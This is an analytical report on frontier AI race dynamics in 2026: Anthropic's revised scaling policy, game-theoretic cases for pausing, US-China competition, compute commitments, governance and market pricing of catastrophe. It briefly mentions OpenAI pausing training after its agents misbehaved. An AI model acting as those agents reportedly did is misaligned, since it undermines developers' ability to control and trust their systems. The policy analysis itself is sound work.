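Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers how the company manages catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, tied precautions to a series of safety levels. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company would pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. This promise did not depend on what competitors did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

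Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause. A pause now depends on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its rivals. The policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which the total danger depends on every developer, and if a careful one paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now lists separately what Anthropic will do regardless of others and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it "cannot commit" to the second list unilaterally. An appendix adds commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions.

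The policy's recommendations for all developers and Anthropic's own commitments differ most for the most dangerous systems. Once a model could double the pace of AI progress, the policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, and that even malicious staff with full access could not use them to cause such harm. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security projects, complete logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports that an outsider reviews. It says it can't guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe.

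A company in a prisoner's dilemma would speed up even if its rival were careful. Anthropic says it would match careful rivals, which is how a firm behaves in a stag hunt. The same reasoning can explain the condition about its lead. Suppose a leader wins 80% of the time if both firms are careful, and 90% if it alone is fast. Speed then adds only 6.3 to its expected prize, so it should choose caution against a careful rival once *L* passes 157.5, compared with 662.5 in an even race. But such a policy restrains a firm least when the race is closest, which is also when the leading team in the 2013 model cuts the most corners.

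The promise to match others requires little of a company until they act, so one that always meant to race could have made it too. The timing of Anthropic's change is also revealing, since its policy says the scenario in which a careful developer pauses and the others don't "has not yet arisen". One executive asked why the company should make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But dropping a commitment in preparation for a race can itself cause the race. Rivals that had some hope of Anthropic pausing now have less, and in a stag hunt players cooperate only if they trust each other to do so.

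Other leaders describe the same preference. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every company and country would join. "I think so," he said, adding that the coordination would be hard (quoted in Shapira, *Special Report*). Assuming he and Amodei both mean what they say, each would hold back if he could count on the other to do the same.

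### "Someone else will build it"

Anthropic argues that a careful company should stay at the front for the world's sake as well as its own, because otherwise a careless one would win. Elon Musk has similarly said that he is building AI he considers dangerous because it would happen even without him, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

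A developer can be right to argue that staying in the race lowers the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a careful company's AI would carry a 5% risk and a careless rival's would carry a 20% risk, and that each company is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 12.5% with both in the race. If the careful company leaves, the rival wins and the risk rises to 20%.

But that calculation assumes that the rival behaves the same way whether or not it has a strong competitor. Suppose competition makes both companies hurry, so that the risks rise to 10% and 30%. The overall risk with both in the race is then 20%, and the careful company has not reduced it by staying. If the effect of competition is any larger, the careful company makes the world more dangerous by taking part. Which case applies depends on how much a company's presence speeds up the others, not on its good intentions, and none of the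 companies that rely on the argument has published an estimate of that effect.

The history of AI companies gives some reason to worry that people who distrust existing developers will add to the competition by starting their own. Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology. People who thought OpenAI was too careless left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. In each case, the founders could claim to be adding a more responsible developer.

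Gary Marcus suspects the argument is mainly an excuse. In 2026, headlines reported that Anthropic wanted a pause. Marcus objected in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* that the company wanted people to discuss an option it would probably never use, while citing the "least cautious actors" to justify rushing ahead. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators access and helped propose binding rules, so the charge that it only talks looks less fair now, but it has still not stopped building more powerful models.

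The blogger Scott Alexander offers a more careful defence. He thinks a global pause would be best, but objects to campaigns for companies to stop unilaterally and for worried employees to resign. Zvi summarises his reasoning in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that without one, humanity's chances depend on how many people at the leading companies take alignment seriously. A campaign that persuades those people to leave would therefore make things worse. Zvi agrees that this is true of the world as a whole, but not obviously of one more person or company. He also rejects outright the idea that a harmful act becomes acceptable because someone else would do it anyway.

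Alexander's point is stronger for individuals than for companies. If a safety researcher leaves, the company may well hire someone less worried. If a leading developer stops training frontier models, it removes one of a few competitors, stops using its best ideas to advance them, and gives governments evidence that the danger is real. Those effects could outweigh the loss of its good example, but might not if its customers and staff moved to a rival.

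### Whether a company could stop alone

Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who thinks companies overstate the coordination problem, told Reuters that they could stop unilaterally. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a pause in which a developer announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps also smaller research aimed at more capable models. The developer defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with everyone, and moves the affected staff to alignment and products rather than dismissing them. If the other developers don't follow, it resumes training.

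That last condition changes a rival's incentives. A rival that ignores an unconditional pause can be fast while the other firm is careful, which is the best row in the table. A rival that ignores Irving's pause has this advantage only briefly before both are fast again. In the long run, it must choose between both being careful, worth 49.5 − 0.01*L*, and both being fast, worth 46.5 − 0.07*L*. Both being careful is better even for a rival that cares only about the prize.

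The firm that pauses first takes a risk, because its rivals can gain ground while it waits. Suppose both firms are fast, and a firm that pauses alone loses a tenth of what it would lose by staying careful against a fast rival. At an *L* of 1,000, the pause is worth trying if it has at least a 1.2% chance of working. At an *L* of zero, it needs about a 48% chance. So a company that cares only about profit could reasonably refuse, while one that truly fears a catastrophe would need a very good reason not to try. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and a company would lose more if investors or customers left during the pause.

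Irving accepts that conditional pauses also have a weakness. A company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are really following, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that hidden progress makes this problem worse.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, thinks executives have less freedom than this. He told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm" but can't do it alone, because investors would fire them. Some had said so publicly and others had told him privately, according to Market Realist's *Top researcher warns Big Tech’s AI race is like playing ‘Russian roulette’* (2026).

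Irving's answer that rivals might follow a pause if they saw one doesn't address Russell's point that owners could replace a careful chief executive with a faster-moving one before any rival had time to respond. If Russell is right, the relevant *L* is the investors', which may be much lower than the chief executive's. The private conversations he cites are impossible to check, and an executive has an obvious motive to tell a worried scientist that the decision is out of his hands. In 2026 OpenAI paused some training after its agents misbehaved, and Sam Altman kept his job, which shows that investors tolerate a short interruption with a clear cause but leaves open whether they would tolerate an open-ended one.

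Some opponents of regulation, such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, agree with Irving that laboratories can slow down without anyone's approval. But Sacks sees their appeals for government help as requests for protection from competitors. Amodei replies that a collective slowdown needs at least a waiver from competition law, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, supports him. It explains that American courts could treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as an illegal restriction of output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. But a company that stops its own training needs no waiver, so the legal obstacle to agreements makes acting alone look better by comparison.

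There is a little evidence that one company's move can lead others to follow. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised to do the same. Accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so this doesn't prove that Irving's plan would work, but his theory predicts this kind of response and a strict prisoner's dilemma does not.

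### Whether the United States and China are in the same game

American developers and politicians most often reject a slowdown because of competition with China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual view that this competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country should race whatever the other does. Racing leaves less time for caution and for society to adapt, winning may bring less than supporters of racing think, and a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race as well. If these drawbacks are large enough, racing is not always the better choice, and the two countries are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

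The main dispute is over how bad it would be to come second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between a moratorium, with a safety level of 1, and a race, with a safety level of 0.85. The winner of a safe contest gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, so *W* measures the advantage of winning. A country that races while its opponent pauses improves its odds of winning, but by less when the technology is unpredictable. If the countries are evenly matched, the model's formula gives the racer an 82% chance of winning when uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale) and 57% when it is higher (0.5).

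We can turn those odds into a decision by assuming that the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster, and that a disaster is worth 0 to both countries. In the first case, a country should break a joint moratorium only if *W* is above 0.39. In the second case, no possible value of *W* would justify breaking it. Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" amounts to a *W* of 1. Someone who expects the country that finishes second to have similar systems a year later, as has happened with most technologies, would set *W* much lower.

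The two countries also differ from two companies, in some ways that favour restraint and others that hinder it. A government answers for the lives of its citizens, so its *L* ought to be far higher than a firm's. But no court can enforce an agreement between the two governments, and each can hide a military programme more easily than a company can hide its products. Their November 2024 agreement to keep AI from making decisions about nuclear weapons shows that they can recognise a shared danger, but it required neither side to give up anything it clearly wanted.

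Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think verification is possible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their proposed agreement would have inspectors monitor any collection of more than 16 advanced chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and would stop training above a set amount of computation. Better algorithms could gradually let violators do more with fewer chips, so the agreement would also restrict some research, though research is much harder to inspect than chips.

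The two sides are also unevenly matched. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. A leader with a comfortable margin gains less from going faster, as in the example of the 80% favourite. But Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

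People usually cite that estimate as an argument against pausing. It also implies that American companies could slow down together for some months without falling behind China. Much of the pressure on Anthropic comes from OpenAI and Google, which are under the same American laws and could join it in a slowdown without an agreement with Beijing.

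## How investment sets the pace of development

Even if every American developer agreed to slow down, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to pay for computing power they have already ordered. Both companies raised money from investors who expected rapid growth, then committed far more than they had raised to chips and data centres. They now need higher revenue to cover those commitments, which requires releasing better models on time. A pause would cost money at each step, and shareholders, suppliers and lenders would bear much of the loss.

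### Raising money on expected growth

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and then to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Investors expect this growth to continue. In May 2026 they valued the company at $965 billion, according to a CNBC figure cited in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). On November 19 its shares began trading on the Nasdaq, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The offering broke the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and the chip maker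 AMD among the buyers, all of which profit when developers buy computing power.

OpenAI is finding money harder to raise. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it sought another $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but demand fell short. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had not completed the round by December 1. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* relays a CNBC report, also based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI completed a round of $15 billion at the same valuation. OpenAI had planned to list its shares in 2026, but its president, Greg Brockman, now says publicly that it expects to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to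 be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The Financial Times' sources expect the listing in the first half of that year.

A developer that paused while raising money would probably have to accept a lower valuation. Its existing shareholders, including employees, would bear most of the loss. If OpenAI's valuation fell from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, its shareholders would lose $150 billion on paper. But to raise $20 billion, the company would have to sell 1.6% of its shares instead of 1.4%, so its budget would hardly suffer. The company would be in danger only if investors stopped buying at any reasonable price.

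### Ordering computing power years ahead

The Financial Times counted about $410 billion of capital expenditure by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2025, mainly on data centres and chips, and about $725 billion planned for 2026 as of their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July.

Developers have to reserve this capacity long before they know how much they will need. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, according to a November 10 filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from October 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI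 Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Spread evenly over four years, that would be nearly $190 billion a year. OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, according to Exame.

Some of this money is more firmly committed than the rest. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), which covers a slightly earlier version of the filing, reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. But $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. Anthropic can also leave its contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice from March 2027.

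If a pause lasted so long that Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers and their lenders would share the loss. In one deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that buys $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that after a default, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. With $50 billion outstanding and a sale price of $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warns that such guarantees protect individual lenders but may concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

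### What six months of idle chips would cost

Suppose Anthropic stops training and researching new models from January to June 2027 but continues to serve its customers. Three assumptions give a rough cost:

- The $70.7 billion falls due evenly, at about $5.9 billion a month.
- Two-thirds of the capacity would have gone to research.
- Anthropic has to pay for all of it, used or not.

The capacity it no longer needs for research then costs 6 × $5.9 billion × ⅔, or about $23.6 billion. The two-thirds comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which estimates that at least 66% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

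Anthropic could afford this. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the November share sales brought in about $105 billion more, so paying for the idle chips would take roughly a tenth of its money. Its suppliers would still be paid, and its shareholders would bear the cost. In a longer pause, Anthropic could end the SpaceX contract, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts at about $3.1 billion a month from December. SpaceX could then use the chips to train its own models, so Anthropic's pause might speed up a rival.

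The chips also would not have to sit idle. Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool for all kinds of work, and says that customers want more than it can supply. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5 billion on extra short-term capacity at prices well above those of its long contracts. It could use the spare chips to serve customers or support safety researchers, and if it found a use for half of them, the waste would fall to $11.8 billion. Finding uses for the chips would be harder if every developer paused at once, because they would all have spare capacity to sell.

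Lost growth could easily cost more than idle chips. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October. If it would otherwise have kept rising by $10 billion a month, and the six-month pause stopped that growth completely, Anthropic would lose $17.5 billion of revenue during the pause. Even if growth then resumed at its old pace, the run rate would still be $60 billion lower than without the pause, costing another $30 billion over the next six months. These assumptions are pessimistic, since Anthropic would continue to find new customers for its existing models. In a joint pause, customers would also have no newer model to switch to, so the cost of lost growth depends far more on what rivals do than the cost of idle chips does.

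### Earning the money back with the next model

The table compares the two companies' finances. Anthropic's figures come from its filings, as Mint, Infobae and EconoTimes report them. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so its figures come from reports by Hindustan Times, Exame and Interfax-Ukraine.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | About $50 billion, end of November (unnamed sources) | $81 billion, end of October |
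| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | About $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Cash and similar assets, end of September | Over $130 billion | $132 billion, before its share sales |
| Computing commitments | About $750 billion by the end of the decade | $900.9 billion by 2045 |

Reported figures for AI companies' finances can be misleading. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion. In November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said publicly that it had been close to $50 billion at the end of the third quarter. Her figure is the better one to use. Anthropic's most quoted loss, $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, is mostly an accounting charge for financing instruments that became more valuable as the company did. Its operating loss for the period was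 $693 million.

Anthropic has promised its suppliers much more money than its customers have promised it. Roughly 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver in June. That is less than two months of revenue at the October run rate. Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

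More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter before its filing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Prices for older capabilities fall quickly, and freely downloadable models are only about four months behind. A developer that stopped releasing new models would soon be selling something that customers could get elsewhere for much less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, without which the company expects to lose to its rivals. If he is right, its shareholders have funded the acceleration that worries Hubinger.

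OpenAI's revenue this autumn gives a rough idea of how much a company loses by holding back a model. Sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, but it then held back GPT-6.1, planned for October, over safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources say that by the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue had not grown for two months and was nearly 20% below its internal outlook. They mainly blame the weak reception of GPT-6.2, but that model came out in November, so it can't explain why revenue didn't grow in October. The shortfall is about $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. Even if holding back GPT-6.1 caused all of it, which nobody has shown, OpenAI lost less per month than the idle chips would cost Anthropic.

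### Companies founded on concern about risk

The two companies under this pressure began as attempts to make AI safer. Altman, Musk, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, so that it could develop AI for everyone's benefit without having to earn a return. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but much of that never arrived. Training large models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion.

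Anthropic's seven founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, had all worked at OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had funded research on existential risk for years, led the company's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The next large investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who also gave heavily to causes concerned with the dangers of AI and was later convicted of fraud. By October 2026, before its public offering, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz.

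Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners. They promised to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised $1 billion within three months, and by April 2025 investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product to sell.

These histories suggest that warnings about AI help a company most at the beginning. Tallinn invested in Anthropic because he was worried about AI, and the first researchers joined for similar reasons. The large investments came later, once ChatGPT and Claude had paying customers, and those investors would probably have backed any company growing as fast. Safe Superintelligence is the exception because it raised billions without a product, but Sutskever's research record may have attracted its investors more than his fears about AI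 did.

### Structures meant to keep investors from setting the pace

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic knew that investors might push for faster development, and both companies limited investors' power. OpenAI created a subsidiary in 2019 that capped investors' returns, and the cap for the first backers was 100 times their investment. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to shareholders.

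The board used this power on November 17, 2023. Four of its six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving almost no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

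The nonprofit had complete legal control of the company but could not enforce its decision, because the staff could take their knowledge to Microsoft, which had the money and chips to employ them all. Still, this was a poor test of whether a board could stop a dangerous project. A law firm's review found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. Employees who had seen evidence of a dangerous model might have sided with the board, or at least been less likely to leave together.

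Investors had more direct influence on OpenAI's next structure. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which it could halve if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October, removing the caps on returns and becoming a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the directors. Under terms agreed with the attorney general of Delaware, when deciding on safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is a strong formal protection, but OpenAI restructured on a schedule that suited its investors.

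Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. The seven founders share 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Business partners mainly hold shares without votes, which matters because Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%.

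Under these rules, investors could not simply replace Dario Amodei if he paused development, although Stuart Russell suggests they would. The trust's directors could, so the structure protects a careful chief executive only as long as the trustees support him. The trust is also supposed to restrain a reckless chief executive, but it looks weaker at this because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule it. They could apparently do so by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in November 2023.

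Investors and suppliers can also influence the pace through their loan terms, even if they have no votes. Broadcom may finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's lease payments through notes that can convert into shares. According to UA.News, the notes carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add nearly $1.7 billion a year. A pause that reduced revenue could trigger that rate, even if the trustees favored caution.

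On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He added that the offering had put the company in a stronger position to keep that promise. The cash makes a pause more affordable, as the idle-chip example shows. But it came from investors who expect growth, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still makes most of its promised pacing conditional on what the rest of the industry does.

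### Money for safety research

Investment also funds safety work, but nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of a frontier developer's spending that goes to it. The nearest comparison, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, concerns funding for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. The UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in resilience grants, and Anthropic announced $10 million for research on AI's economic effects, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has made a larger pledge of $25 billion, but this also covers health research.

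The foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. According to Kahawatungu, Anthropic likewise plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the offer price. Such gifts could pay for far more safety research than governments do today. They also give the charities a reason to want the companies to grow. If a pause in development lowered share prices, the charities would have less money for the safety research that the pause was meant to allow.

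Safety researchers need computing power as well as money, and a developer has to divert it from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares two sources mathematically. Taking chips from research on more capable models delays the next model, while taking them from customers makes today's service worse. Once that research uses more than 64% of the total computing power, taking chips from it does the developer less harm than taking them from customers. The paper places one frontier developer above this threshold because at least 73% of its computing costs lie outside serving paying customers. That matches Anthropic's accounts, but the 73% includes free access to Claude. Excluding free access leaves about 66%, based on Tom's Hardware's estimate, and some of that is staff using Claude for ordinary work. Anthropic may therefore be above or below the threshold.

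### Shortages of chips and power

Investors can't speed up AI development much if there is no more computing capacity to buy. UA.News reports in *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) that Anthropic already can't meet all its customers' demand, and that it warns of chip shortages and of delays in connecting to the electricity grid because of permits and lawsuits. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

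When the supply of chips is fixed, extra money mostly raises their price and determines which developer gets them. The high prices Anthropic paid for short-term capacity are consistent with this. Over several years, money increases supply by paying for new factories, power plants and data centres. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so a fall in investment early in 2027 would probably slow development most in 2028. For the same reason, the pace of development over the next few months depends largely on money that investors committed before the Hugging Face attack.

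Investors can also slow development. In the autumn of 2026 they gave OpenAI less money than it wanted, when investors generally were becoming uneasy about the cost of data centres and doubted that the revenue would come soon enough. No account of that round gives the risk of catastrophe as a reason.

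## How investors and markets price a catastrophe

An investor can believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still buy shares in an AI company. If AI does kill everyone, her shares will be worthless, but so will any other investment she could have made. The danger may give her a moral reason to stay away from AI, and a reason to spend more and save less, but it gives her almost no financial reason to choose a supermarket's shares over an AI developer's.

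### Two shares and a 10% risk

Suppose an AI share and a supermarket share each cost $100. If humanity survives the next few years, the AI share will be worth $130 on average and the supermarket share $120. If humanity doesn't survive, both will be worth nothing.

| Chance of extinction | Expected value, AI share | Expected value, supermarket share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $130 | $120 |
| 10% | $117 | $108 |
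| 50% | $65 | $60 |

The AI share is worth 8.3% more in every row because the risk reduces both values by the same proportion. Gold and cash offer no protection either. Permanent disempowerment would have much the same effect if people survived but lost their property rights.

A frightening forecast can make an AI company's shares more attractive, because AI that is powerful enough to be dangerous could also earn enormous profits if nothing goes wrong. For example, news of a breakthrough might raise the risk of extinction from zero to 10% but also raise the value a share would have if humanity survives from $130 to $150. The share's expected value would then rise from $130 to $135.

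### Losses that fall on other people

Many disasters would leave courts and stock markets standing, and shareholders would then lose money that others might not. Limited liability restricts that loss to the value of their shares. Take a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, that is deciding whether to release a model early. There is a 90% chance that the release adds $300 billion to the company's value. There is a 10% chance that it causes $5 trillion of damage to other people, and the courts make the company pay until it is bankrupt. The expected results are:

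- for shareholders, 0.9 × $300 billion − 0.1 × $1.5 trillion = a gain of $120 billion
- for everyone together, 0.9 × $300 billion − 0.1 × $5 trillion = a loss of $230 billion

The second sum leaves out any benefit to customers, which could be large. The first would be the same if the damage were $50 trillion, since shareholders have nothing more to lose once the company is bankrupt. The threat of lawsuits can therefore deter a company from causing moderate harm, but it is a poor deterrent against the worst disasters. (A pension fund that owns a slice of every listed company has more reason to worry, because a disaster would also hit its other shares.)

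A single investment can cause large expected harm to other people. Suppose that all the money in this company together adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, and that each dollar contributes equally. Someone who invests $10,000 raises her own chance of dying by about 1 in 15 billion, which she can reasonably ignore. Across 8 billion people, the same increase amounts to about half an expected death. The assumption is only illustrative, and buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no new money. But the example shows how investors can each act sensibly for themselves and still fund something bad for all of them.

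### What moves one share against another

No probability of extinction changes which share is the better buy, but laws, lawsuits and smaller disasters can. The two-share example has a 10% risk of extinction. If there is also more than about a 14% chance that a strict new law halves the AI share's value to $65 without affecting the supermarket, the supermarket becomes the better investment.

Investors who don't fear for their lives may still sell AI shares after a warning if they think the warning makes regulation or a pause more likely.

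A warning about encryption in December 2026 shows how a survivable harm affects prices. Anthropic had disclosed that an internal version of Claude could solve mathematical problems important to cryptography, according to NDTV Profit's *US Stock Market Today*. On December 3, the US National Security Agency urged organisations to replace outdated encryption. American shares slipped at first, and bitcoin, which relies on encryption, fell to its lowest price in two years (Choe, 2026, *Bitcoin drops toward $53,000, and U.S. stocks slip after a warning*). But Kiplinger's *Dow Snaps Winning Streak as Salesforce, Nvidia Tumble* reports that the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler gained more than 14%, and that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended the day up 0.06%. Investors moved money towards companies that would profit from the threat, whereas extinction would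 leave no such companies to buy.

### Prospectuses and insurance

The warning of existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus has little effect on this choice. It gives no probability, and investors have no better asset to switch to if it comes true. A disclosure about lawsuits or export controls should matter more to the share price, because those would hurt Anthropic but not the supermarket. The price has also moved a great deal while the warning stayed the same. The shares sold for $83 in the November offering, fell below that the following week and were at $110.76 on December 1, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

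Insurers have to think about disasters that they would survive but might not be able to pay for. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered general liability clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer may use these clauses because it worries that many customers will claim at once, even if it doesn't think the harm is likely.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance of a claim this year. The expected cost is $10 million. If the claims are independent, the total will almost never exceed $25 million. If all 1,000 firms use the same AI model and one fault would hit them all, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of a $1 billion bill. The expected cost is still $10 million, but a $1 billion bill could bankrupt the insurer. Where insurers refuse cover, AI companies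 and their customers bear more of the risk themselves. This gives them some reason to be careful, but not to guard against damage beyond the value of what they own.

### Shares after the warnings of September 2026

Shares in American chip makers fell sharply on Monday, September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, which Altman and Musk had endorsed. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks them, was down about 6% in early trading, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). By the end of the day, though, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had lost only 0.56% and the S&P 500 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown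 warnings* (2026).

Alphabet and Microsoft rose that morning. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson quoted in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), said that if AI progress slows, these companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already have, which improves their cash flow. Nvidia would lose orders. Meta also rose, according to Roytburg and Reuters, although The Straits Times reported that it fell. Software companies gained too, with Adobe up 3.6%. Investors had feared that AI would disrupt software companies, and a slowdown would give those companies more time.

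This pattern fits fear of a slowdown much better than fear of catastrophe, because someone newly convinced that AI might kill everyone would have no particular reason to buy Adobe shares.

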